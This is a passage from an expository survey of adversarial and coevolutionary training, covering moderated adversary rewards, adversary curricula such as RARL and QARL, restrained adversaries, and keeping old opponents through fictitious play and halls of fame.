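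These figures probably overstate the harm to an ordinary learner, because the strings Cartlidge measured were themselves earning the moderated reward, whereas the learners in the two-population runs always gained by winning. But the direction of the effect is unsurprising, because an adversary that does best by winning half as often as its strongest rival is under little pressure to improve. Cartlidge and Bullock warn that the two sides can remain closely matched while both are stuck below the best solution.

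### Moderation compared with resource sharing

Disengagement involves a loss of variety in scores, and evolutionary algorithms already had methods for keeping populations varied. In resource sharing, for example, each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the learners that beat it, so learners gain more by beating opponents that others can't. If ten learners beat opponent A and only one beats opponent B, each of the ten gets a tenth of a point for A, and the one gets a whole point for B. Moderation would be redundant if it only had the same effect as resource sharing.

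Cartlidge and Bullock designed a matching game to find out. Two populations of 50 play it, again with strings of 100 bits. Each contest uses either the positions where the adversary has ones or the positions where it has zeros, and the learner wins if its bits match the adversary's in at least 30 of those positions. The probability that a contest uses the ones rises with their number, x, and equals ½[1 + tanh((x − 50)/7)], which is 50 per cent for an adversary with 50 ones and about 88 per cent for an adversary with 57.

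A learner made entirely of ones matches every position in a contest over ones and none in a contest over zeros. It beats an evenly balanced adversary half the time but nearly always loses to one that leans towards zeros. A learner with an even mixture is harder to exploit, but against a balanced adversary it would match only about 25 positions by chance, which is too few to win, so learners have an incentive to specialise.

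The experiment compared four conditions:

- With λ = 1 and no sharing, the learners cycled. The whole population swung towards ones, the adversaries moved towards zeros, and the learners followed them. The adversaries won most contests and sometimes all of them.
- With λ = 1 and sharing, the learners split into two groups, one specialising in ones and the other in zeros. Together they won about half their contests, but each learner was very vulnerable to an adversary that played the other half of the game.
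- With λ = 0.5 and no sharing, the learners became generalists that could beat some adversaries in either half of the game.
- With λ = 0.5 and sharing, the learners first split into the two groups and then merged into generalists.

Resource sharing made the learners different from one another, while moderation made each learner more versatile. An agent that has to face unfamiliar opponents alone needs versatility, because it can't rely on learners from the other group. Cartlidge and Bullock regard the two methods as complementary, and Juillé and Pollack had needed both. The evidence is thin, since it consists of one typical run for each condition and the experimenters did not test the finished learners against new opponents.

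Rewarding adversaries for losing also creates a risk of collusion, which Cartlidge illustrates with chess. If everyone deliberately loses when playing Black, everyone wins half their games and nobody learns to play. He found no sign of collusion in the matching game. The adversaries stayed close to 50 ones, where they are hardest to predict, while colluding adversaries would have become uniform and easy to match.

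### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps the numbers if the larger one comes first. For three numbers, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 sorts any list. For longer lists, designers have competed for decades to find the shortest network. In an experiment published in 1990, Hillis evolved networks while also evolving the test lists to make them fail. His best network for 16 numbers used 61 comparisons, one more than the record, while evolving networks against random lists had produced one with 64.

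In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock tested moderated adversaries on a task where learners had to sort lists of 13 numbers. Each learner was a network of 45 comparisons, the fewest known to be enough for the task, and each adversary was a set of 40 lists. Their early version of the rule rewarded an adversary most when the learner succeeded a quarter of the time. They ran each condition 30 times with populations of 25, 50 and 100, using the same computing time for each size. Moderation clearly improved the networks at a population of 25, and the advantage shrank steadily as the populations grew. The pattern was similar on lists of eight numbers, but the differences were smaller because learners did well with or without moderation.

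Cartlidge repeated the experiment with populations of 25, 49, 100 and 225, again with 30 runs of each. Networks evolved at λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5 were significantly better than those evolved at λ = 1, with the phantom parasite, or against random lists, especially in small populations. Training against fully virulent adversaries was not significantly better than training against random lists until the population reached 100. In another version, the networks and lists occupied a grid and competed only with their neighbours. Reducing virulence then helped at every population size, probably because lists that repeatedly face the same family of networks can specialise in its weaknesses.

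The results fit the theory, since small populations are more likely to disengage. But they could also mean that moderation substitutes for a larger population, which a designer with enough computing power might prefer to use. The 2002 paper calls its evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse.

These experiments come closer than Counting Ones to testing robustness. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so 8,192 lists are enough to test a network for 13 numbers completely. The score is the share of those lists that the network sorts, so it averages over all possible opponents, including those that didn't appear in training. It doesn't measure the worst case, because a network that sorts 99 per cent of the lists still fails every time against an attacker who can choose one of the others.

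### Letting the algorithm choose the virulence

The best virulence differs from one problem to another. A virulence of 0.5 produced generalists in the matching game but limited strings to 75 per cent ones in Counting Ones. The best virulence also changes during a run, as one side gains an advantage and then loses it. In 2003, Cartlidge and Bullock had not found a successful way to adjust virulence automatically, and were experimenting with an interface that let a person adjust it by hand.

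A year later, Cartlidge measured engagement by counting how many different scores occur in a population. A string that plays five opponents can have 11 possible scores, from five losses to five wins, with draws worth half. If the population's scores cover 8 of the 11, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 0.7. One version of his method set λ equal to this number, with a minimum of 0.5. When he again made a population play itself, the population reached 99.2 per cent ones, about the same as with λ = 1. The method also greatly reduced disengagement in lopsided contests. But on sorting networks it did no better than a fixed λ of 0.5 or 0.75. Measured engagement there was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so the method kept λ at its minimum.

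Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, replaced this with a method that works somewhat like a thermostat. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, set it out, the algorithm updates λ after each generation t:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + Δₜ, where Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + α(1 − μ)(τ − X̄ₜ).

Here X̄ₜ is the adversaries' average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is their target score, which the designers set at 0.56. When the average is above the target, λ falls, and when it is below, λ rises. The learning rate α, set at 0.0125, controls how fast λ changes. The momentum μ, set at 0.3, carries over part of the previous change so that λ changes smoothly.

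If the adversaries keep winning 90 per cent of their games, the gap is 0.56 − 0.90 = −0.34 and λ falls by about 0.004 per generation, taking about 60 generations to go from 1 to 0.75. A population could disengage long before then. For the first few generations, the algorithm therefore uses Δₜ = (0.5 − X̄ₜ)/t instead, which can cut λ from 1 to 0.5 in a single step if the adversaries win every game at the start.

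Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud report that, on sorting networks and maze navigation, their method was more efficient than both a fixed virulence and an algorithm that archives useful past individuals. The designer no longer has to choose λ, but the method has three settings of its own. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, found that populations under the method sometimes disengaged late in runs of 1,000 generations. They suggested that the settings, which came from shorter runs, might need recalibrating.

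Their alternative, substitution of the fittest, has no settings. When the gap between the two sides widens, it replaces some of the best individuals on the leading side with copies of the worst, and does the opposite on the trailing side. In 2022 they compared the three methods on a version of Counting Ones with 55 combinations of mutation bias and 100 runs of each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 100 runs for 35 of the combinations, adaptive virulence for 22 and fixed virulence for 11. But the learners found a perfect string in all 100 runs for 17 combinations with substitution, 16 with adaptive virulence and 18 with fixed virulence. Fixed virulence lost engagement most often but did as well as the others at producing good learners, partly because some populations disengaged only after the learners had succeeded, which does no harm if the designer saves the best learner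 during the run.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge also tried a practical task, recommending meals and exercise to suit a person's preferences. With a fixed λ of 0.75, small populations disengaged about as often as they did without moderation, but the recommendations were still significantly better. Adaptive virulence improved them further, and substitution of the fittest did best. So moderation can apparently help even where it does little to prevent disengagement, which the original theory does not explain.

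### Moderated rewards in reinforcement learning

The λ rule does not appear to have spread to reinforcement learning. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents that improve by interacting, still describes adversarial training as rewarding each side for defeating the other.

Two recent experiments support the idea that a learner needs an opponent that keeps pace with it. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker and a team of defenders learned against each other, and when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped making progress. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a programming agent that learned both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. It did better than a version that only repaired bugs from earlier runs. However, neither experiment compared a moderated reward with a full one.

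*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) comes closer, although it uses evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A language model repeatedly rewrote the rules that two groups, cooperators and adversaries, followed in a game about contributing to a common fund. When the adversaries' only aim was to lower the cooperators' score, that score stayed near 0.20. When the adversaries also aimed to be productive themselves, both groups ended near 0.78. The higher score does not show that these cooperators were more robust, because they earned it against adversaries that had something to gain from peace. They might have done just as badly as the earlier cooperators against adversaries that only aimed to lower their score.

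Another difficulty with applying the λ rule to a single learner is that it would reward a win rate, not the ability to tell good play from bad. An adversary could resign a quarter of its games at random and win the rest. If its strongest rival won every game, it would earn the full reward at λ = 0.75, but its losses would have nothing to do with how well the learner played. This can't happen in Counting Ones, because a string cannot lose on purpose and every loss means the learner had more ones. In a game like chess, the designer would have to reward something more specific, such as losing more often to the learner's better checkpoints than to its worse ones.

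## The case for starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it

In Cartlidge's experiments, moderated adversaries kept the contest going, but learners could level off below the best solution because their adversaries were never rewarded for playing at full strength. An adversary curriculum might avoid this drawback by starting the learner against a weaker adversary and finishing against the strongest one available. The designer has to decide how to weaken the adversary at first and when to strengthen it.

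### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Most of this work builds on RARL, a method for training simulated robots introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). The goal was to train robots that would still work when the physics changed. A designer can't list every way a real floor or motor might differ from the simulated one, but many differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, is like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore added an adversary that pushes the robot at chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker, and gains whatever reward the robot loses. They call the learner the protagonist.

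The algorithm trains the learner for a number of rounds against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against the fixed learner, and repeats. The adversary learns to aim its pushes. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, the adversary pushed a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more.

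Pinto and colleagues trained 50 learners per task with the adversary and 50 without. The learners trained with it coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with a new adversary trained against them after they had stopped learning. They often did better even when nothing disturbed them. The best two-legged walker trained with the adversary scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained alone. On a one-legged hopper, the two methods were about equal.

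In RARL, the designer sets the adversary's strength by capping the force it can use. A cap of zero gives ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the learner from completing its task, which is a form of disengagement.

### Why a strong adversary can make training unstable

Instability can appear even in very simple systems. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studied linear-quadratic problems, in which forces have proportional effects and the penalty for an error grows with its square. It found that RARL's alternating updates can easily destabilise the system the learner is trying to control.

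For example, suppose a learner balances a pole so that any tilt shrinks by 10 per cent at each time step. After 50 steps, less than 1 per cent of the tilt is left. Then suppose the adversary learns to push in the direction of the tilt, hard enough to add 20 per cent of it at each step. The tilt now grows by 10 per cent per step, and after 50 steps it would be 117 times as large. In practice the pole falls early in every game, so the learner gets very little experience of keeping it up.

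Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observed something similar in a simulated walker. They sampled its posture and speed at 50,000 moments during RARL training, and the sample was heavily skewed towards moments when the walker was low, tilted and barely moving.

The adversary often has the easier task, as in Cartlidge's sorting example. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to disrupt it is easier than learning to control it. They warn that an adversary of the wrong strength can make the learner less robust.

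### An adversary that starts out making mistakes

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, let the adversary use its full force from the beginning but make it choose its actions partly at random. They call their method Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or QARL. It adds two terms to the usual contest between a learner's policy π and an adversary's policy σ:

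max over π, min over σ, of u(π, σ) + βH(π) − αH(σ).

As before, u is the learner's average payoff. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are. The adversary minimises the whole expression, so it gains by lowering the learner's payoff and by being unpredictable. The temperature α sets the weight on the adversary's unpredictability, and β does the same for the learner.

The adversary's best policy under this objective is a softmax, a rule that turns scores into probabilities. It chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(−u(a)/α), where u(a) is the learner's expected payoff after that action.

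Suppose the adversary has two possible pushes. Push A would leave the learner with a payoff of 10, and push B with 12, so A does more harm. The adversary chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2/α)).

| Temperature α | Probability of push A | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.5% | 10.95 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 10.54 |
| 0.2 | 99.995% | 10.00 |

The adversary acts almost randomly at a high temperature and almost always does the most harm it can at a low one. Reddi and colleagues describe the temperature, α, as controlling the adversary's rationality, with higher values making it less rational.

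The adversary makes small mistakes much more often than large ones, unlike an opponent that plays a random move on a fixed fraction of its turns. If an adversary with a temperature of 2 had a third push to choose from, one that would leave the learner with a payoff of 32, it would choose that push about once in 80,000 pushes and B about a quarter of the time.

Randomness also makes the adversary's behavior change more gradually. Suppose training has made the two pushes almost equally harmful, with A worse for the learner by 0.1. A perfectly rational adversary always uses A. If the learner's next update makes B worse by 0.1 instead, the adversary switches entirely to B, so the learner faces a different problem. For an adversary with a temperature of 2, the same update lowers the probability of A only from 51.2 to 48.8 per cent.

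If each agent's probabilities follow this rule given the other's, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey described in 1995 as a way to model players who sometimes choose worse options. As both temperatures approach zero, the equilibrium approaches one in which both agents play minimax strategies. QARL can therefore start with an easier problem and gradually turn it into the original one.

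### When the temperature falls

A designer could simply lower α at a steady rate, but it is hard to know in advance what rate a learner can keep up with. QARL adjusts α according to the learner's results. In each round of training it draws several temperatures from a probability distribution, and the two agents play at each of them. It then moves the distribution as close as it can to a target near zero, subject to two limits:

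- The learner's expected return must stay above a threshold, ξ.
- The new distribution can't differ too much from the previous one.

In theory, the adversary starts out completely random, which requires an infinite temperature. In the experiments, the average temperature started at 0.05 and the target average was 0.001. At 0.05, the adversary is close to random only if its choices make very little difference to the learner's return, so it may have started out stronger than it does in theory.

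Reddi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. They set ξ at 5. The temperature fell when the robot's return against the adversary was above 5, and stayed the same or rose when the return was below 5. A rise made the adversary more random again.

The thresholds were low. For a walking robot that had to run, ξ was 10, while the finished learner scored 336 against a newly trained adversary. The rule therefore prevents a collapse, but it isn't designed to keep the two sides evenly matched. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud's adaptive virulence is, and it uses a target score for adversaries to do so.

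When Reddi and colleagues set too strict a limit on the size of each change, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When they set too loose a limit, the adversary's behavior changed faster than the learner could adapt, the learner's return dropped, and the curriculum stalled.

### Results on 15 control problems

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with four other methods on 15 simulated control problems. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any adversary as the baseline. The alternatives were RARL and three variants of it:

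- MixedNE-LD keeps the adversary at full strength but adds random noise to the learning updates, to help the agents escape from poor solutions.
- Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises the adversary's force on a fixed timetable. The force is zero for the first 40 of 200 rounds, rises steadily until round 160, and then stays at its maximum.
- The force curriculum uses QARL's automatic rule, but the rule controls the maximum force instead of the temperature.

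After training, they measured what they call performance by freezing each learner and training a new adversary to beat it. They measured what they call robustness by removing the adversary and changing physical properties such as mass and friction. The table shows the average change relative to SAC.

| Method | How the adversary changes during training | Against a newly trained adversary | In changed environments |
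|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | Becomes less random | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | Full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | Full strength throughout | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | Force rises on a timetable | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | Force rises as the learner copes | −14.7% | −3.3% |

When tested against a new adversary, only QARL's learners did better than learners trained without adversaries, and the margin was small. The other four methods also used adversaries in training, but on average their learners did worse in this test than learners trained without them. QARL helped most in changed environments, where its gain over SAC was more than twice that of the next best method.

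The gain varied a lot between tasks. In changed environments, QARL's average score was 87 per cent above SAC's for the hopping robot (43 against 23) but only 20 per cent above it for a running robot modelled on a cheetah (276 against 230). Training against a full-strength adversary, as RARL does, did the most damage in a task where a cart had to swing a pole upright and earned a reward only when it succeeded. Against a new adversary, agents trained with RARL averaged 47, compared with 188 for SAC and 203 for QARL. Early in training, an agent rarely earns a reward in this task, so an adversary can easily remove the little reward the agent has to learn from.

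In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The robot trained with RARL settled on a poor strategy. The one trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and use the others to push itself forward. It could withstand wind four times as strong as in training, although capping the adversary's strength during training does not guarantee robustness beyond that cap.

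A later comparison by Wu and colleagues was less favourable to QARL. They used QARL's published code and settings to rerun QARL, RARL, CAT and SAC on four control tasks, with five runs of each, and trained a new adversary against every finished learner. QARL's average was 9 per cent higher than RARL's on one task, almost equal on another, and 2 and 5 per cent lower on the remaining two. These differences were all smaller than the variation between runs. CAT again did badly, especially on the cheetah and on balancing a pole. It is therefore uncertain whether QARL does better than RARL against a trained attacker. These figures are not direct evidence about QARL's larger advantage in changed environments.

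### Limited rationality and limited force

The force curriculum is the most useful comparison for working out why QARL did well. Both methods started with a weak adversary and brought it to full strength by the same rule. QARL, which limited the adversary's rationality, improved both scores. Limiting the adversary's force instead made both scores worse than training with no adversary, so QARL's benefit can't come from the adversary's weakness alone.

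A likely explanation is that the two kinds of weak adversary give the learner different early experience. Under QARL, the learner meets strong pushes from the first game, although many are badly aimed. Under the force curriculum, it first learns to walk with almost no disturbance, and may settle on a way of walking that fails once the pushes become strong. Reddi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Limiting force doesn't always fail, since in the maze the force curriculum was the only method besides QARL whose robot sometimes succeeded in much stronger wind.

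The poor results of CAT are harder to interpret. Its adversary interfered with the learner's actions, whereas the adversaries in QARL, RARL and the force curriculum pushed the robot from outside. CAT's adversary also chose each disturbance by a simple search instead of learning a policy. Either difference might matter more than the schedule for strengthening the adversary.

Reddi and colleagues also tried simpler ways of lowering QARL's temperature, and tested the learners in changed environments. On the hopping task, the automatic rule scored 28, a steady decline in temperature scored 19, and a version that drew only one temperature per round scored 13. The last result might mean that learners benefit from varied adversaries as well as weak ones. But the automatic rule scored 43 on the same task in the main comparison, so gaps of this size may be partly due to chance.

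### Making a schedule of increasing power work

Strengthening an adversary gradually can work if the designer checks that the learner has coped with each stage. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) studied adversaries that alter what a learner sees. In the video game Pong, the adversary could change the brightness of every pixel by up to a set amount on a scale of 0 to 255. They found that simply raising this limit step by step worked extremely poorly.

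The method adds two options. At each level of attack, it can train several copies of the learner, each starting from the best one so far, and keep the one that does best. It can also skip levels that this copy already withstands. Skipping mainly saves time, though it sometimes produced a more robust learner.

Training several copies can raise the chance of completing the schedule. Suppose a training run has a 50 per cent chance of coping with each new level, and there are five levels. A learner completes the schedule about 3 per cent of the time with one attempt at each level, and about 85 per cent of the time with five.

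In Pong, the resulting learners played almost perfectly when the adversary could change each pixel by 25 steps of brightness. Earlier methods could tolerate at most 5 steps, and one of the strongest scored −17.7 at 25, where −21 is the worst possible score. However, repeated attempts need more computing, and part of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several runs.

A learner's predictions can also become unreliable when its adversary gets stronger, a problem that a more recent method addresses. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains a system to keep drones apart while an adversary interferes. Each time the adversary's strength rises by one step, the algorithm first adjusts the critic, a second network that predicts the learner's future reward, until the pattern of its prediction errors resembles the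 pattern at the previous level. It then updates both agents' policies. The adversary gets stronger after a set number of episodes, however well the learner is doing, so this schedule lacks the safeguard of QARL's threshold.

### Adversaries that must leave the task solvable

Another way to restrain an adversary is to reward it only for difficulties that some agent could overcome. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do this with a third agent, called the oracle, which trains to do as well as possible in whatever conditions the adversary creates. With w as a weight between 0 and 1, the adversary's reward is

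w × (−learner's return) + (1 − w) × (oracle's return).

At w = 1, this is an ordinary adversary. At w = ½, it maximises the learner's regret, using the oracle in place of the best possible agent.

Suppose the learner is a car joining a motorway, and the adversary controls another car. If the adversary blocks the lane completely, both the learner and the oracle score 0. If it drives aggressively but leaves a gap, the learner scores 2 and the oracle 8. An ordinary adversary would block the lane, because the learner then scores less. An adversary with w = ½ earns 0 for blocking and 3 for leaving a gap, so it leaves the gap. Once the learner also scores 8, leaving the same gap earns this adversary 0 and it has to find a new difficulty, so the contest gets harder as the learner improves, without a preset schedule.

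Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the task. After about 20 rounds, the ordinary adversary had learned to block the lane before the learner could enter it, and the learner's reward stayed at the minimum for the rest of training. Against the restrained adversary with w = ½, the learner learned to cross quickly to the far lane. It then handled other cars of varying aggressiveness much better.

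In a second task, the learner had to land a spacecraft whose controls responded late, and the adversary chose the delay. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 produced the most robust learners. Learners trained with weights of 0.6 and 1 became too cautious, and those trained with a weight of 0, where the adversary's only objective was for the oracle to do well, weren't robust.

The method's second component gives it the name Stackelberg, after a type of game in which one player moves first and the other responds. When the learner updates its policy, it takes into account how the adversary will probably react, whereas in RARL it treats the adversary as fixed. Even with w held at ½, training was much steadier with this kind of update, so some of the improvement in stability comes from anticipating the adversary rather than restraining it. Anticipation takes a lot of computing, which grows with the square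 of the number of adjustable values in the policy.

Wu and colleagues restrain the adversary only when the learner is already struggling. Their method, RACER, builds on QARL and gives the adversary a reward of −(r + R), where r is the learner's reward and R measures how close the learner is to failing. For the walking robot, R includes a penalty when the torso drops below a height of 1.2. At a height of 1.0, this penalty is 0.2 multiplied by a weight. The adversary therefore loses some of its reward when it keeps a stumbling robot down, but not when it disturbs a steady one.

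On the running task, this produced higher and more consistent returns than an adversary that ignored risk. Making the adversary attack harder when the robot was in trouble destabilised training. Against newly trained adversaries, the full method scored higher than QARL by 18 per cent on running, 31 per cent on a hopping robot that had to stand, and 6 per cent on the cheetah, with no difference on balancing a pole. The hopping result is weak evidence because the variation between runs was as large as the average score.

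RACER also changes how the learner estimates future reward, and Wu and colleagues found that both parts contributed. Restraining the adversary mainly sped up early learning, where a curriculum should help. But the designer has to know which postures are risky and choose a threshold for each. Juillé and Pollack's formula for cellular rules had a similar limitation.

### Adversaries in cooperative games

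In a game where two agents share a reward, an adversary can harm the learner by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary also ruins its own score in the underlying game. The learner learns nothing from such an adversary because no policy would help.

Their remedy is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one partner it might have. For example, in a game where the learner and the adversary each choose between two options, both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The adversary also has a third option, which makes both lose 1. An unrestricted adversary always takes the third option, but the requirement rules it out because it is not a best response to any partner. The adversary can still choose whichever of the first two options the learner is worse at matching. This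 gives the learner a reason to choose each option half the time, which earns it 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

Here, a "rational" adversary is one whose behavior would serve it best with some other partner, whereas in QARL a more rational adversary is better at harming the learner.

An algorithm can't easily check every possible partner, so Lauffer and colleagues use a method called rational policy gradient. The adversary trains only to earn as much as it can with a partner called a manipulator, so it is always learning to cooperate with someone. The manipulator learns to steer the adversary towards habits that are bad for the learner by calculating how its own behavior will affect the adversary's next update. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

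In the cooking game Overcooked, this method exposed a serious weakness in an agent trained by self-play. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. It relied on its partner moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary had learned to move anticlockwise, which works well when both players do it.

Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to train learners in a game about collecting coins of the same colour. A learner given ordinary adversarial training scored 0 in training and against every later attack. One trained against rational adversaries scored 0.65 in training and at least 0.72 against two kinds of rational attack. An agent trained by self-play scored higher in training, at 0.98, but was less robust, falling to 0.16 under the more damaging of the two attacks. All three learners scored 0 against an adversary that was free to sabotage the game.

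This is good evidence for restricting adversaries in cooperative games, but not in zero-sum ones. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that harms the learner as much as possible is also doing the best it can for itself, so it already complies and the restriction doesn't weaken it.

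## The case for keeping old opponents in the pool

A curriculum drops weak adversaries as the learner improves. Many designers instead keep old opponents in training to the end. The learner can beat most of them by then, and the designers keep them in to make sure it doesn't lose that ability.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) describes an example of forgetting from earlier work. Researchers trained an attacker against a frozen agent, then trained the agent to resist that attacker. This worked, but the agent did worse against its original, ordinary opponent, and a newly trained attacker could still beat it.

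How often a learner has to meet an old opponent to keep a skill depends on how much an update would gain against other opponents and lose against the old one. Suppose an update would raise the learner's win rate by 10 percentage points against its current opponent and lower it by 30 points against an old one. If the old opponent takes a share q of the games, the average win rate changes by 10(1 − q) − 30q points, so training favours the update unless q is at least a quarter. In general, the threshold is g/(g + l), where g is the gain and l is the loss. An opponent with 1 per cent of the games can block an update only if the loss against it is at least 99 times the gain elsewhere. This assumes that the learner has to choose between the two skills. Often some other update would preserve both, and then training favours that update even if the old opponent has only a small share of the games.

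### Fictitious play

The idea of preparing for everything an opponent has done so far is older than self-play. In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to solve games. Each player records the other's past moves and plays a best response to an opponent who picks from that record at random, with old moves as likely to be picked as recent ones.

In the same year Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. A player's average strategy is the proportion of rounds in which the player has used each option. Robinson showed that the exploitability of these averages shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate, even though the players may keep changing their moves.

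In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players start with rock, and each changes its throw only when another would do strictly better against the opponent's past throws. Both then throw paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times, and keep cycling in longer and longer runs. After 46 rounds, each has thrown 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors. The best attacker against that mixture always throws rock and gains 0.13 per round. After about 10,000 rounds, the best attacker against the mixture of past throws gains less than 0.01 per round. Yet in any single round each player makes one predictable throw, and an attacker who knew that throw would win every time.

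The theorem's guarantee applies to the average over the whole history of strategies, but designers who use self-play usually keep only the final checkpoint. To benefit from the guarantee, they would have to pick a checkpoint at random for each game or train an agent to imitate the average. The theorem also assumes exact best responses, while a learning algorithm finds only approximate ones.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, even the averages may never converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 using a two-player game with three strategies per player. The averages do converge in some other games, including those in which all players receive the same payoff.

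### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew brought a similar idea to evolutionary algorithms in 1997. Their algorithm saves the best individual from each generation in an archive called the hall of fame, and new individuals compete against members of the archive. A champion from generation 10 can therefore still affect selection in generation 1,000, long after its descendants have changed their strategy.

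*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against earlier ones, and global progress is against all possible ones. A hall of fame directly rewards historical progress. Its supporters hope that global progress will follow, because an individual that has to beat hundreds of different earlier opponents may need a method that also works on opponents it has never faced.

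Whether keeping old opponents makes an agent more robust depends on how varied they are. They all come from the same training run, so many may share the same habits. Simione and Nolfi cite a 1998 experiment with predator and prey robots, in which robots that evolved against an archive of all past opponents became steadily better at beating its members but were less effective than robots that evolved without an archive. Simione and Nolfi attribute this to overfitting to the archive and to the growing number of old opponents, which can push evolution into a mediocre solution early on.

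### Fictitious self-play

Brown's method requires a player to compare every possible strategy, which is impossible in a game as large as poker. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver extended it to games played over many moves, calling it fictitious self-play. A later version, neural fictitious self-play, gives each player two neural networks. As *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* summarises it, one network uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response, and the other uses supervised learning to approximate the player's average past strategy. After training, the player should use the second network, because the average strategy is what converges.

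Drawing opponents from a pool of checkpoints is a simpler approximation of fictitious play. If each checkpoint is close to a best response to the ones before it, a uniform draw from the pool stands in for the opponent's average strategy. Most designers who use a pool depart from this, for example by favouring recent checkpoints or by stopping each round of training well short of a best response, so they follow the principle of fictitious play without its guarantee.

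### Simulated wrestlers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) ran an influential early test with deep reinforcement learning in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They trained simulated bodies to compete in four physical games, including sumo wrestling and a race in which two agents start face to face and try to reach goals behind each other. When two four-legged "ants" learned the race against each other's latest versions, one became much better early in training and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when each agent met randomly chosen old versions of its rival, probably because the trailing agent could still win some games against them, so both sides still had something to learn from.

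Bansal and colleagues then tested how old the opponents should be. At iteration v, they chose the opponent at random from the versions between iterations δv and v. With δ = 0.5, a learner at iteration 1,000 could meet any version from iteration 500 onwards. For each of two bodies, a humanoid and an ant, they trained a sumo wrestler at each of four values of δ and had the four wrestlers compete against each other. The table shows each wrestler's average results against the other three, and the remaining matches were draws.

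| Versions in the draw | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Drawing opponents from the whole history was clearly best for the ant. For the humanoid, it was much worse than drawing from the most recent half, and led to as many losses as training against the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a good opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid cannot stand and loses within a few steps. Old opponents can therefore be too weak to be worth keeping, and how soon that happens depends on the game.

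The table measures robustness against unfamiliar opponents from the same project, not against a trained attacker. Each setting has only one wrestler, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Bansal and colleagues also tested how long a sumo-wrestling agent could stay upright in simulated wind. In the lightest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestler seems to have learned to keep its balance by competing, but the test did not separate the effect of old opponents from the effect of wrestling.

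### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Two of the best-known game-playing systems of 2019 also kept past versions in training. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat only its current way of playing. We can't tell from the victory alone how much the games against past versions helped.

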